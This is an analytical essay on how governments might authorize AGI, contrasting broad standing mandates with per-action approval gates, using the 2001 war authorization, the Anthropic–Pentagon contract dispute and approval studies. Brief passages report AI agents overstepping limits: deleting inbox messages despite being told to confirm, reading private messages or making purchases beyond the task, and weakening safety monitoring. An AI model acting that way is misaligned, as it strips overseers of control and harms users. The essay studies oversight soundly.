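# Standing authorizations and per-action consent for government use of AGI

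## Authorizing an AGI to act for a government

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a group of them, able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. A government could give an AGI almost any task that officials now do at a desk, from auditing tax returns to planning a military campaign. A national AGI operation is work that an AGI does under the authority of a government, or of several allied governments. The AGI's mandate is the text that defines what it may do and for what purpose.

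The law might require several people or bodies to approve an AGI's mandate, so that no single leader can direct the system alone. They could approve something as broad as "defend national security" once, and everything the AGI did afterwards would rest on that one decision. They could instead approve each action separately, but they would stay in control only as long as they could keep up with the requests. Most of the practical difficulty lies in finding an arrangement between the two.

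### What an AGI could do for a state

A committee that can more or less follow the work of a ministry's human staff could not keep up with AGI working for a government at scale. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Each copy would work around the clock and might do a month's thinking, or even a year's, in a day. A state could use that labor for weapons research, cyber operations, strategic planning or public administration. The estimate is rough and assumes systems well beyond those of 2025, but the committee would have the same problem even if the estimate were far off.

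O'Keefe (2026) gives a more concrete case in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, which argues for congressional approval of the riskiest government systems. O'Keefe imagines an AI that combines data many agencies already lawfully hold with purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications. The system looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information, and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It would probably find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed, but it would also let a malicious government systematically investigate its opponents and leave its friends alone. Each step might be lawful on its own, so it matters a good deal whether the people in charge approved the system as a whole, each type of investigation, or each warrant.

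Who those people would be depends partly on whether a company, one government, or a group of governments builds the AGI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) predicts that if a private company were first, its government would step in hastily. It adds that under the obvious arrangement, a project's governing board would have the final say wherever the AGI's written rules are unclear. In an extreme case, which the note calls speculative, the first project gains such a large lead that its board becomes something like a world government. Even short of that outcome, the board's terms of approval would matter a great deal.

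### How governments use AI now

The United States offers the clearest public example. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies already use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems available. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes for logistics, intelligence and general "warfighting". By September 2026 the Pentagon was running commercial models on both classified and unclassified networks. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, says users of Maven, a military data and targeting system, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster still. The Pentagon was phasing out Anthropic's models after a dispute over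 contract limits, and a court ruled in its favor later that month, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Much of the everyday use is fairly modest. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal intended for more than three million personnel, now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. The portal's version of ChatGPT handles unclassified documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration. One official complained to DefenseScoop in September that the portal did not let users build agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took twenty minutes with Claude at home.

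Other parts of the military do have agents, and the best parallel to a national AGI operation is probably in Army Cyber Command, which set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build them. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports the procedure as described by Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command. The agents first train in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Human operators check their work, retrain them, and over time let them into the Army's part of the defense network. Eubank said that no agent had strayed yet, and that the command means to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time." This is a sensible way to build trust in a new tool, but on Eubank's account the command decides for itself when to widen the agents' authority, and he mentions no outside body that must agree.

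The US government is also turning to AI for intelligence and targeting. The National Security Agency wants AI to speed up analysts' work on large stores of data (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*), and a new agentic AI tool is meant to give US commanders new target options within seconds (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*). Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites reports that Claude played a part in the US raid against Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and assisted with targeting in the fighting with Iran. It also notes that no rule specifically covers general-purpose AI in the US military. A Defense Department directive covers autonomous weapons, but the department could rescind it at any time.

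### Why require several people to agree?

A head of government who orders something unlawful today needs other people to carry it out. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values and interests, as O'Keefe notes, and a separate duty to obey the law. They also lack many of a president's legal protections, so they have reason to worry about prosecution. Some refuse, while others stall, ask for the order in writing, or lose the file. In South Korea in 2024, several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented something much worse. The friction of a large bureaucracy also limits how much a leader can do.

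An obedient AI workforce would remove this check. It would have no career to protect and no fear of prison, and it could act in unison faster than any person could object. O'Keefe argues that a wicked official can do only so much harm alone, whereas one AI system might eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy. Forethought adds that strikes and civil disobedience lose their force once a ruler can replace the strikers.

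Developers can train an AGI workforce to refuse orders. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes the document Anthropic wrote to shape Claude's character, which likens a Claude that refuses to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) makes the more general point that designers can permit or require an AI to refuse certain commands, much as people expect subordinates to question illegal orders. In its report, Forethought does not expect slavish loyalty by default. It predicts pressure to make AI systems follow the law and ethical norms as well as their leaders' instructions, and significant scrutiny of the systems used in the military and government. But it warns that leaders who push hard enough might still get their way.

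These are grounds for hope, but the check still depends on whoever specifies the model. Anthropic says that its document is for its general-access models and that some specialized models do not fully fit it. The customer may also want a model that rarely refuses. The contract papers that Biddle obtained include a clause asking OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the clause was in a draft and is not in the final contract, although a government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version and then withdrew the confirmation. Even if the clause was only in a draft, it shows what at least some people in the department wanted. A model that reliably follows the law would still be a limited check. O'Keefe, who has argued for building such models, concedes that the law has gaps and that a clever system will be good at finding them.

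Joint consent gives the power to refuse to a group of key-holders. A required number of them, say four out of five, must agree before the AGI may be used. A key-holder can be any person or body named in the rules, such as a minister, a court, a legislative committee or, in an alliance, another government. Forethought sees the same advantage in a multinational project, since the other members can resist if one government turns authoritarian. Published proposals differ on who should hold the keys and what should require their approval.

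Joint consent has two weaknesses as a replacement for the human check. The obvious one is that thousands of soldiers might refuse an order, whereas there may be only five key-holders for a determined leader to pressure or persuade. The less obvious one is that a soldier refuses at the moment of acting, looking at the crowd, while a key-holder sees only what the request describes, perhaps months in advance. If the key-holders approve only a general purpose, and do it once, they have not replaced the soldier's judgment, which was about particular acts. The strength of joint consent therefore depends on what the key-holders are agreeing to as well as how many of them must agree.

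Joint consent helps prevent the people who command an AGI from misusing it. It does much less against an AGI that departs from its instructions, since such a system could ignore a mandate signed by all five key-holders.

### Standing authorization, per-action consent and the levels between

A standing authorization is one approval that covers an open-ended series of later actions. Per-action consent is a separate approval for each action before the AGI takes it. They can be seen as the two ends of a scale of how much a single approval covers. This section uses four levels of consent along that scale, each defined by the point at which the key-holders must agree. The table applies them to an invented case in which a government asks an AGI to protect the power grid from hackers.

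| Level of consent | What the key-holders approve | What they leave to the AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Protect the national power grid from intrusion | All plans, operations and actions |
| Plan | Monitor the utilities' control networks, fix known weaknesses, shut out any intruder | When and where to do each of these |
| Operation | Over ten days, remove one identified intruder from the substations of one region | The order and timing of the steps |
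| Action | Disconnect one server at one substation | Carrying out the step |

Suppose the AGI concludes that the surest way to protect the grid is to break into the intruder's computers in another country. Consent to the goal arguably covers this, but consent to the plan in the table does not, so the AGI would have to ask again. If the key-holders are asked to consent to the operation, they also learn which region is at stake and for how long, and they can ask whether any hospitals there might lose power.

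Lower rows are not always safer, because the bottom row has problems of its own. If the ten-day operation takes 5,000 separate actions, and reading each one takes a minute, every key-holder who reads them all spends more than eight hours a day on it for the whole ten days, while the intruder moves about. The key-holders could also approve a hundred requests to disconnect a server, each harmless by itself, and miss that together they black out a city. It is also unclear what counts as one action. Scanning ten thousand devices might be one action or ten thousand, and somebody has to decide which. If the AGI decides, it has some say over how closely people watch it.

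Scope limits, sunset clauses and deeper consent make the middle of the scale usable. A scope limit is a term in the mandate that restricts purpose, means, targets, place, quantity or users. The grid mandate might confine the AGI to networks inside the country, which would bar it from acting on the intruder's computers abroad. A sunset clause ends the authorization on a set date, or when some condition is met, unless the key-holders renew it. Renewal is a new decision to continue, and it can be a thorough review or a formality. Under deeper consent, the key-holders approve the goal, but the AGI also needs their agreement to plans or operations below it, perhaps only to those that could cut off customers' electricity.

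A mandate can combine all four. It will probably also need an emergency rule, because an attack at night may leave no time to find four key-holders.

### What there is to go on

As of early December 2026, no public national AGI project operates under rules like these, though a secret one could exist under rules that nobody outside it has seen. Two recent American initiatives do not appear to be exceptions. President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October, which Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes as a task force that coordinates federal efforts and reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) found that Trump had not said what powers it would have or who would oversee it. The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, with initial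 operations due by October 1, 2027, to bring the military's drone programs under one headquarters. It is not an AGI project, but the plan for authorizing it is relevant here. A new command of this type needs a statute, yet the planning memo obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, says that if Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Public ownership of the AI companies is still only a proposal, which Ackerman (2026) argued for in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

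The evidence is therefore indirect. Some of it comes from published proposals for how joint control of an AGI might work, which nobody has tried. A much longer record comes from the law of war, surveillance and emergency powers, where legislatures and courts have spent decades approving broad powers and then finding out what officials did with them, though those officials were human and comparatively slow. Researchers and companies have also begun to measure how people supervise AI agents, including how carefully they read what they approve. These measurements cover real AI systems, but mostly in settings such as software work, where a careless approval does far less harm than it would on a power grid.

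## How one broad approval comes to cover later actions

When a mandate names only a purpose, somebody still has to work out what the purpose requires. Suppose the key-holders in the power grid example approve one line, "protect the national power grid from intrusion". The AGI breaks this into sub-goals, such as finding weak points in the utilities' networks and learning who is trying to get in. To learn who is trying to get in, it could monitor traffic on those networks, buy data about the people who work there, search their email, or break into the intruders' computers abroad. Breaking in may depend on an unrepaired flaw in the intruders' software, which gives the AGI a reason not to warn the software's maker. If it stays silent to protect the grid, it leaves everyone else who uses the software exposed, possibly including some of the utilities.

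Usually, whoever directs the AGI from day to day will decide which of these steps the approval covers, or the AGI will decide for itself if nobody has told it when to ask. The natural test is whether a step helps to protect the grid, and nearly every step will pass because the AGI came up with it for that purpose. A step can pass this test even if the key-holders might have refused it, and under a standing authorization nobody has to ask them. OpenAI disclosed on October 20, 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

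The grant also tends to expand after approval. Terms such as "intrusion" and "security" are vague, so a journalist who obtains a utility's internal documents might count as an intruder. If the utilities later move their control software to a commercial cloud service, protecting the grid comes to include watching the cloud company. A new head of government may also inherit the mandate without having helped negotiate it. Each step that passes without complaint becomes a precedent, and the official who proposes the next one will compare it with the last step rather than with the original text. Officials can cite the key-holders' silence as consent whether the key-holders agreed, were busy, or were never told.

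### An AGI that runs an agency

A mandate to "run this agency" can authorize a great deal, even though it sounds more modest than one to "defend national security". Suppose a food inspection agency has fallen two years behind, and the key-holders approve a mandate for an AGI to run it, with schedules and paperwork in mind.

The agency is behind because it has too few inspectors, so the AGI starts by hiring six hundred. It favors applicants who follow its instructions closely, since they get through more inspections in a week. To pay them, it closes regional offices. It also signs a ten-year contract for factory sensors, which costs less per year than a short one and will outlast the current government. The new inspectors still cannot visit every factory, so the AGI ranks factories by predicted risk and sends inspectors to those at the top, with power to shut them down. Small firms with untidy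 records rank as riskier. To improve its predictions, the AGI then issues guidance asking every factory to send in sensor data hourly. Compliance is voluntary, but a factory that sends nothing counts as high-risk, so the guidance works much like a regulation, though no minister or legislature has seen it.

In a few months the AGI has gone from hiring to spending, enforcement and rule-making. The key-holders considered none of these actions, but it would be hard to argue that any of them falls outside an approval to run an agency.

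A human director makes decisions of all these kinds, often on instructions no longer than the AGI's. Existing law would also rule out some of the AGI's steps, since many governments require agencies to get permission before moving money between budgets and to consult the public before making rules. But key-holders who appoint a human director know roughly what directors do, and that the agency's accountants, lawyers and inspectors can object. If an AGI does most of the work, few of those people may be left. O'Keefe points out that the US Senate confirms only the most senior officials, because considering every employee would leave it little time for anything else. If a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, O'Keefe argues, their design would matter at least as much as who heads it. A one-line mandate for an AGI to run an agency would in effect approve the head and most of the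 staff together.

### The 2001 authorization for the use of force

The Authorization for Use of Military Force is a broad mandate that has been in effect in the United States for twenty-five years. Congress passed it on September 14, 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, and it became law four days later. It lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against "those nations, organizations, or persons" that the president determines "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, or harbored those who did. Its stated purpose is to prevent future international terrorism against the United States by the same nations, organizations or persons.

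On its face, this sentence is narrower than "defend national security", because every target must have some link to the attacks of September 11. But it lets the president decide who qualifies and what force is appropriate. According to *Jayapal, Massie Lead Bipartisan Effort to Repeal 2001 AUMF, End Forever Wars*, from the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, the 2001 authorization is the only such authorization in American history with no named enemy, geographic scope, duration or list of permitted operations.

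The link to the September 11 attacks weakened first. Government lawyers read the law to cover "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that does not appear in it. In a 2012 speech, Jeh Johnson, then the Pentagon's general counsel, defined an associated force as an organized armed group that has entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and is fighting the United States or its coalition partners. This was a reasonable first step, because the law of war has long treated those who join a fight as parties to it. But a group could now be a lawful target even if it had nothing to do with September 11, and the definition sets no limit on how many groups may qualify or where they may be.

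The Islamic State (ISIS) grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, but by 2014 it had broken with al-Qaeda's leaders and was fighting al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, so it was hard to describe as fighting alongside al-Qaeda. The Obama administration argued that the law still covered ISIS because of its origins. Jayapal's office objects to covering such "successor entities" as well as associated forces, and counts more than half a dozen groups against which presidents have used the law. Thomas Massie, the Republican sponsoring a repeal bill with Jayapal, a Democrat, adds that some of the targets did not exist in 2001.

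The list of places grew in the same way. *Looking Back* (Bomboy, 2026) traces it from the invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001 to al-Qaeda in Iraq, raids and airstrikes in Libya, operations against the Abu Sayyaf group in the Philippines, and strikes in Syria and Yemen. A Brown University study that Bomboy cites counted at least 22 countries by 2021, the year American forces left Afghanistan. Presidents also relied on the law to hold prisoners at Guantanamo Bay.

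Congress did not object to most of this, and in a defense law for 2012 it endorsed the phrase "associated forces" for the purpose of detention. The wide reading is now routine. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*, which covers 2025, lists "No change" for both the scope of the 2001 authorization and the groups it covers. Yet on December 25 of that year, American forces struck two ISIS sites in Sokoto State, Nigeria. Nobody needed to widen the law to reach this new battlefield, presumably because earlier readings already covered ISIS wherever it was. The White House does not seem settled on which authority it used. The report's summary puts the strikes under the president's constitutional powers, while its entry for Nigeria puts them under the 2001 law.

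Congress has taken back war authorizations, but slowly. The 2002 authorization for the Iraq war covered "the continuing threat posed by Iraq", and in 2020 President Trump cited it as authority for killing Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general, long after Saddam Hussein's government had fallen. According to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals*, the House first voted to end the 2002 authorization in 2019, and the Senate did not follow until 2023. On December 18, 2025, Trump signed a defense bill that repealed both that law and the 1991 authorization for the Gulf War, the first repeal of a war authorization since 1971. The Senate had approved the measure without objection, but repeal still came six years after the first House vote.

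As of September 2026, the 2001 authorization was still in force, and Jayapal and Massie's bill had not progressed through the House. Because the law has no end date, its supporters need only block a repeal to keep it.

A narrower 2001 law would not have prevented every operation its critics dislike. The White House relied on the president's own constitutional authority, and did not cite the 2001 law, for the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and on boats it says were carrying drugs. Similarly, limits in a mandate for using an AGI would do little good if a leader had another lawful way to use the same system.

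### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The 2001 law at least tied the use of force to particular attacks. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, buys AI services. That language lets the department use a model for any purpose and by any means that the law does not forbid, without tying the use to a particular event.

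Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. When the department demanded "all lawful uses" in the fall of 2025, Anthropic refused, though it agreed to drop most of its restrictions. It kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

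On weapons, the company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which mistakes would be so grave. Its objection to surveillance was mainly about the law. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that AI changes what is possible in ways that "existing law was not written to address". An agency can lawfully buy or collect a great deal of information about people, but until now a shortage of analysts has limited what it could learn from that information. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, supported Anthropic in a brief on how much data the department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it. If they are right, requiring use to be "lawful" restricts an agency much less when it uses AI than when it relied on analysts, even though the law has not changed.

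The Pentagon answered that a supplier should have no say in military operations. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. In support of the government, Thayer (2026) argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military that depends on an AI vendor faces operational uncertainty if the vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

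The phone call is the Pentagon's best argument, because a commander would understandably not want to depend on per-action consent from a private company in the middle of a military operation. However, the call would have been needed only for exceptions to the two limits, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. The limits were purely contractual, and the company could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Amodei had also confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about.

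The Pentagon is right that a company is an odd choice to control how the government uses AI. Voters did not choose it, and its interests are partly commercial. But if the company's limits are removed, the department's own lawyers, not voters, initially decide what is lawful. The organization that directs the AI therefore also decides what its mandate covers. When the work is secret, outsiders may never learn how the lawyers interpreted that mandate.

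Anthropic confirmed its refusal on February 26. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On August 27 Lin set one aside, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A day later, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's views on regulation.

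On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argued the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

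Neither ruling settles what "any lawful use" allows. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any vendor, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to accept limits from anyone. The dispute may discourage other companies from asking for limits. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

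### The case for broad mandates

A serious argument for broad mandates is that nobody can foresee every case. O'Keefe argues for tighter control of government AI, but he accepts that deploying such a system involves a great many choices that Congress cannot easily anticipate, let alone settle in advance. For example, if the 2001 authorization had listed the countries where American forces could pursue al-Qaeda, it would probably not have included Pakistan, where they found Osama bin Laden ten years later. Detailed approval has worked in the past, but for much smaller governments. O'Keefe notes that the earliest Congresses set the number of troops and even their daily rations.

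A narrow mandate can also delay an urgent response. If the key-holders of the grid mandate had authorized work only on the utilities' own networks, the AGI could not respond to an attack through a supplier's network until the key-holders met again. Speed is a large part of the argument for broad mandates, especially in an emergency.

Somebody must therefore have discretion to deal with the unexpected, but it need not be the person who directs the AGI. That person could go back to the key-holders, who are best placed to know what they meant. For the same reason, O'Keefe wants Congress to vote on particular deployments once it can see what the executive branch proposes. Key-holders can also rule out some means without predicting every situation in which the AGI might use them, just as Anthropic excluded two kinds of use without foreseeing each military operation.

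Defenders of broad mandates also argue that courts can read a grant narrowly if officials stretch it, and courts sometimes do. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the 2001 authorization allowed the military to detain Yaser Hamdi, an American captured in Afghanistan, but that he must have a chance to contest his detention before a neutral decision-maker. In 2006, as Bomboy recounts, it ruled that the authorization did not permit the military tribunals the Bush administration had set up. Both cases were about how the government treated prisoners, and neither kept the war from spreading to new groups and countries.

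### A year to correct the tariffs

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives presidents a broad mandate. A president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can take a range of economic measures, including to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign goods. In 2025 Trump cited those words to impose tariffs on nearly every country, and the total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 percent. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the act does not authorize tariffs at all.

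This correction was part of a pattern in which judges recognized that an official had read too much power into a few vague words. Chief Justice John Roberts recalled that the Court had earlier refused to read a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules as a power to cancel $430 billion of debt. It had also refused to read a power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" as a power to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people.

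They had unusually good material in the tariff case, though. None of the nine verbs listed in the act mentions taxes or duties. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the government conceded that the president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime. No president had used the act for tariffs in its half century, so there was no accepted practice to defend. Even then, three justices dissented. Only three of the six in the majority relied on the principle that Congress must speak clearly before it gives away such an important power, while the others thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough.

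A judge asked to narrow "defend national security" would find no list of specific actions in the phrase, and the government might be able to cite several years of unchallenged practice. The two Anthropic rulings show how much a statute's wording matters. The statute in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin ruled that it did not apply to Anthropic. The statute in the appeals court covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and two of the three judges read it to include a company with "noble intentions". The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

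The tariff case was also slow, even though courts treated it as urgent.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Trump orders the first tariffs under the act, on goods from Canada, Mexico and China |
| April 2, 2025 | Trump orders a tariff of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners |
| May 28, 2025 | The Court of International Trade rules against the tariffs, but collection continues during the appeal |
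| August 29, 2025 | A federal appeals court also rules against them, and collection continues |
| February 20, 2026 | The Supreme Court rules that the act does not authorize tariffs |
| Around May 11, 2026 | The government begins to pay refunds |
| July 31, 2026 | Completed refunds reach about $100 billion, including interest |

The correction therefore took just over a year from the first order, and almost nine months from the first ruling against the tariffs. Congress could have ended the emergency sooner, but the president can veto such a measure, so in practice it would have needed a veto-proof majority. The refunds took longer, and almost eighteen months after the first order many importers were still waiting for their money. Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026) gives the dates and the sum returned, and ABC News' *Trump administration pays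 out milestone $100 billion in tariff refunds* (2026) puts the total owed at $166 billion.

An AGI could do far more than a customs service in that time. Forethought considers it possible that each copy could do a month's thinking in a day, in which case a year of litigation would give every copy about thirty years' worth of thought. The importers also knew exactly what the government had done to them, because they had paid the bills, and they could take those bills to a judge. Someone whom an AGI investigates in secret may never find out that there is anything to challenge. And while a court can order the government to return money with interest, it cannot make an agency forget what it has learned about a political opponent.

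## Approving each action separately

Under per-action consent, the key-holders decide on each action before the government takes it, so they can stop a harmful one instead of waiting for a court to undo it afterward. Many programmers already use a version of this with AI agents. Per-action consent fails when there are more requests than people have time to read, and often well before that, because people stop reading carefully.

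### How the gate works

A gate is software that holds each of the AGI's commands until people approve it. Suppose the AGI in the power grid example tries to disconnect a server at a substation. It cannot send the command itself, so it files a request. Each key-holder sees a description, which should cover the server, the reason for disconnecting it and anything that depends on it. If enough key-holders approve, the gate sends the command. If they refuse or don't answer, the server stays connected.

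The approval check has to be separate from the AGI, because an AI system may misread or ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

The key-holders also need a description of the action that they can trust. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval screen that takes its facts from an independent record of what the agent did, because the agent's own account might be wrong. If the details of the action change after approval, the system checks again, so that the action carried out is the one people approved. The screen also quotes the user's original instruction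 next to the request, which would help key-holders who signed a mandate two years ago and don't remember it clearly.

The scope of a refusal is less obvious. If the key-holders will not let the AGI disconnect one server, it might ask to disconnect the next one, or to cut power to the room. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, recommends that permission systems let people show whether they are rejecting a single action or the whole approach. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a cruder rule in auto mode, where an automated check stands in for the user. The agent must stop and turn to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A national gate would need some rule of this kind, since a committee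 cannot keep refusing requests for nearly as long as an AGI can keep making them.

### What the key-holders gain

When each act needs separate approval, it can't proceed if the key-holders stay silent, whereas under a broad mandate officials can treat that silence as consent. The key-holders of the food inspection agency would have seen the ten-year sensor contract before the AGI signed it, and the guidance on hourly data before it reached any factory. They could have refused the guidance and kept the new inspectors. A new head of government would inherit approvals only for acts already under way, and a record would show who agreed to each act.

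People do block some actions that overstep the task when they must approve each one. Yan had 34 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, each of which needed their approval. Eleven actions were part of the job, and the other seven went beyond it, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The participants blocked 60 percent of the actions that went beyond the job and still approved 94 percent of those it required.

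Another 35 people in the experiment first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, and they blocked only 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the job. In 114 of their 140 rules, they told the assistant to ask. But when it did ask, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the job, while the people who had to approve everything let through 40 percent. The reason is unclear, but writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

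### How many reviewers it takes

The staff that a gate needs each day is easy to work out:

reviewer-days = actions × share held × minutes per review × key-holders ÷ minutes in a working day

Suppose a thousand copies of an AGI work around the clock and each takes 200 actions an hour, which makes 4.8 million actions a day. The gate holds one in 1,000 for approval, or 4,800 a day. Three key-holders each spend ten minutes on every request, for a total of 144,000 minutes a day. An eight-hour working day has 480 minutes, so the gate needs 300 reviewers on duty each day. Because the AGI also works at weekends, the government would have to employ about 420 people, each working five days a week.

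The result depends heavily on the share of actions held for review and the time each review takes. The table keeps the 4.8 million actions and the three key-holders fixed and varies the other assumptions.

| Share held | Requests a day | Time per review | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 4,800,000 | 10 minutes | 300,000 |
| 0.8% | 38,400 | 10 minutes | 2,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,800 | 10 minutes | 300 |
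| 1 in 1,000 | 4,800 | 8 seconds | 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 48 | 10 minutes | 3 |

The second row uses a measured figure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8 percent of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models appeared to be irreversible. Many of those were probably minor, since the example it gives is an email to a customer. Still, a government that wanted its key-holders to see every irreversible action might need eight times as many reviewers as in the first calculation.

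A thousand copies is also few compared with the millions that Forethought thinks companies could run by 2030. One company's agents already produce more work than people can read. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' work sessions over five months. That is well over 100,000 sessions a day, and each can contain many actions. OpenAI's software picked out about 1,000 conversations, which staff examined afterwards, so the agents did not have to wait.

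People will disagree about which actions the gate should hold. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model play three reviewers with different temperaments and judge 125 deliberately difficult actions. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one 87. A gate that followed the cautious reviewer would therefore hold 64 percent of the actions, compared with 30 percent under the pragmatic one, and would need about twice the staff. The share of actions held may also rise as agents do more than read and search. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that tools for taking action, such as running code, rose from 24 to 65 percent of monthly downloads of agent tools.

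A government that can afford an AGI can probably afford 300 reviewers, or even 2,400. The larger problem is that the reviewers would not be the key-holders. A minister, a judge and a committee chair would each need a hundred employees to read requests, and an action could go ahead once one junior employee from each office had approved it. The three could tell their staff to pass hard cases upward, but then the staff would decide which cases the key-holders see. If the three read every request themselves and did nothing else all day, the gate could hold only one action in 100,000 for approval.

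The easiest way to reduce the number of reviewers is to have them read faster. At eight seconds a request, four people could do the work of 300. Participants in Yan's study spent about that long on each action, and they approved 40 percent of the overreaching actions.

### How carefully people read

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test so far of how well people catch a dangerous request, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

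The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. An automated check, which used a second AI model to judge the same commands, blocked 89 percent of them. In 800 cases the check blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in only six cases the tester refused a command that the check had allowed. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it about 5 percent of the time. The automated check did equally well throughout the session.

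Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers had little reason to care, since the code was not theirs and nothing could go wrong for them. However, the company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This is consistent with the experiment, although users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

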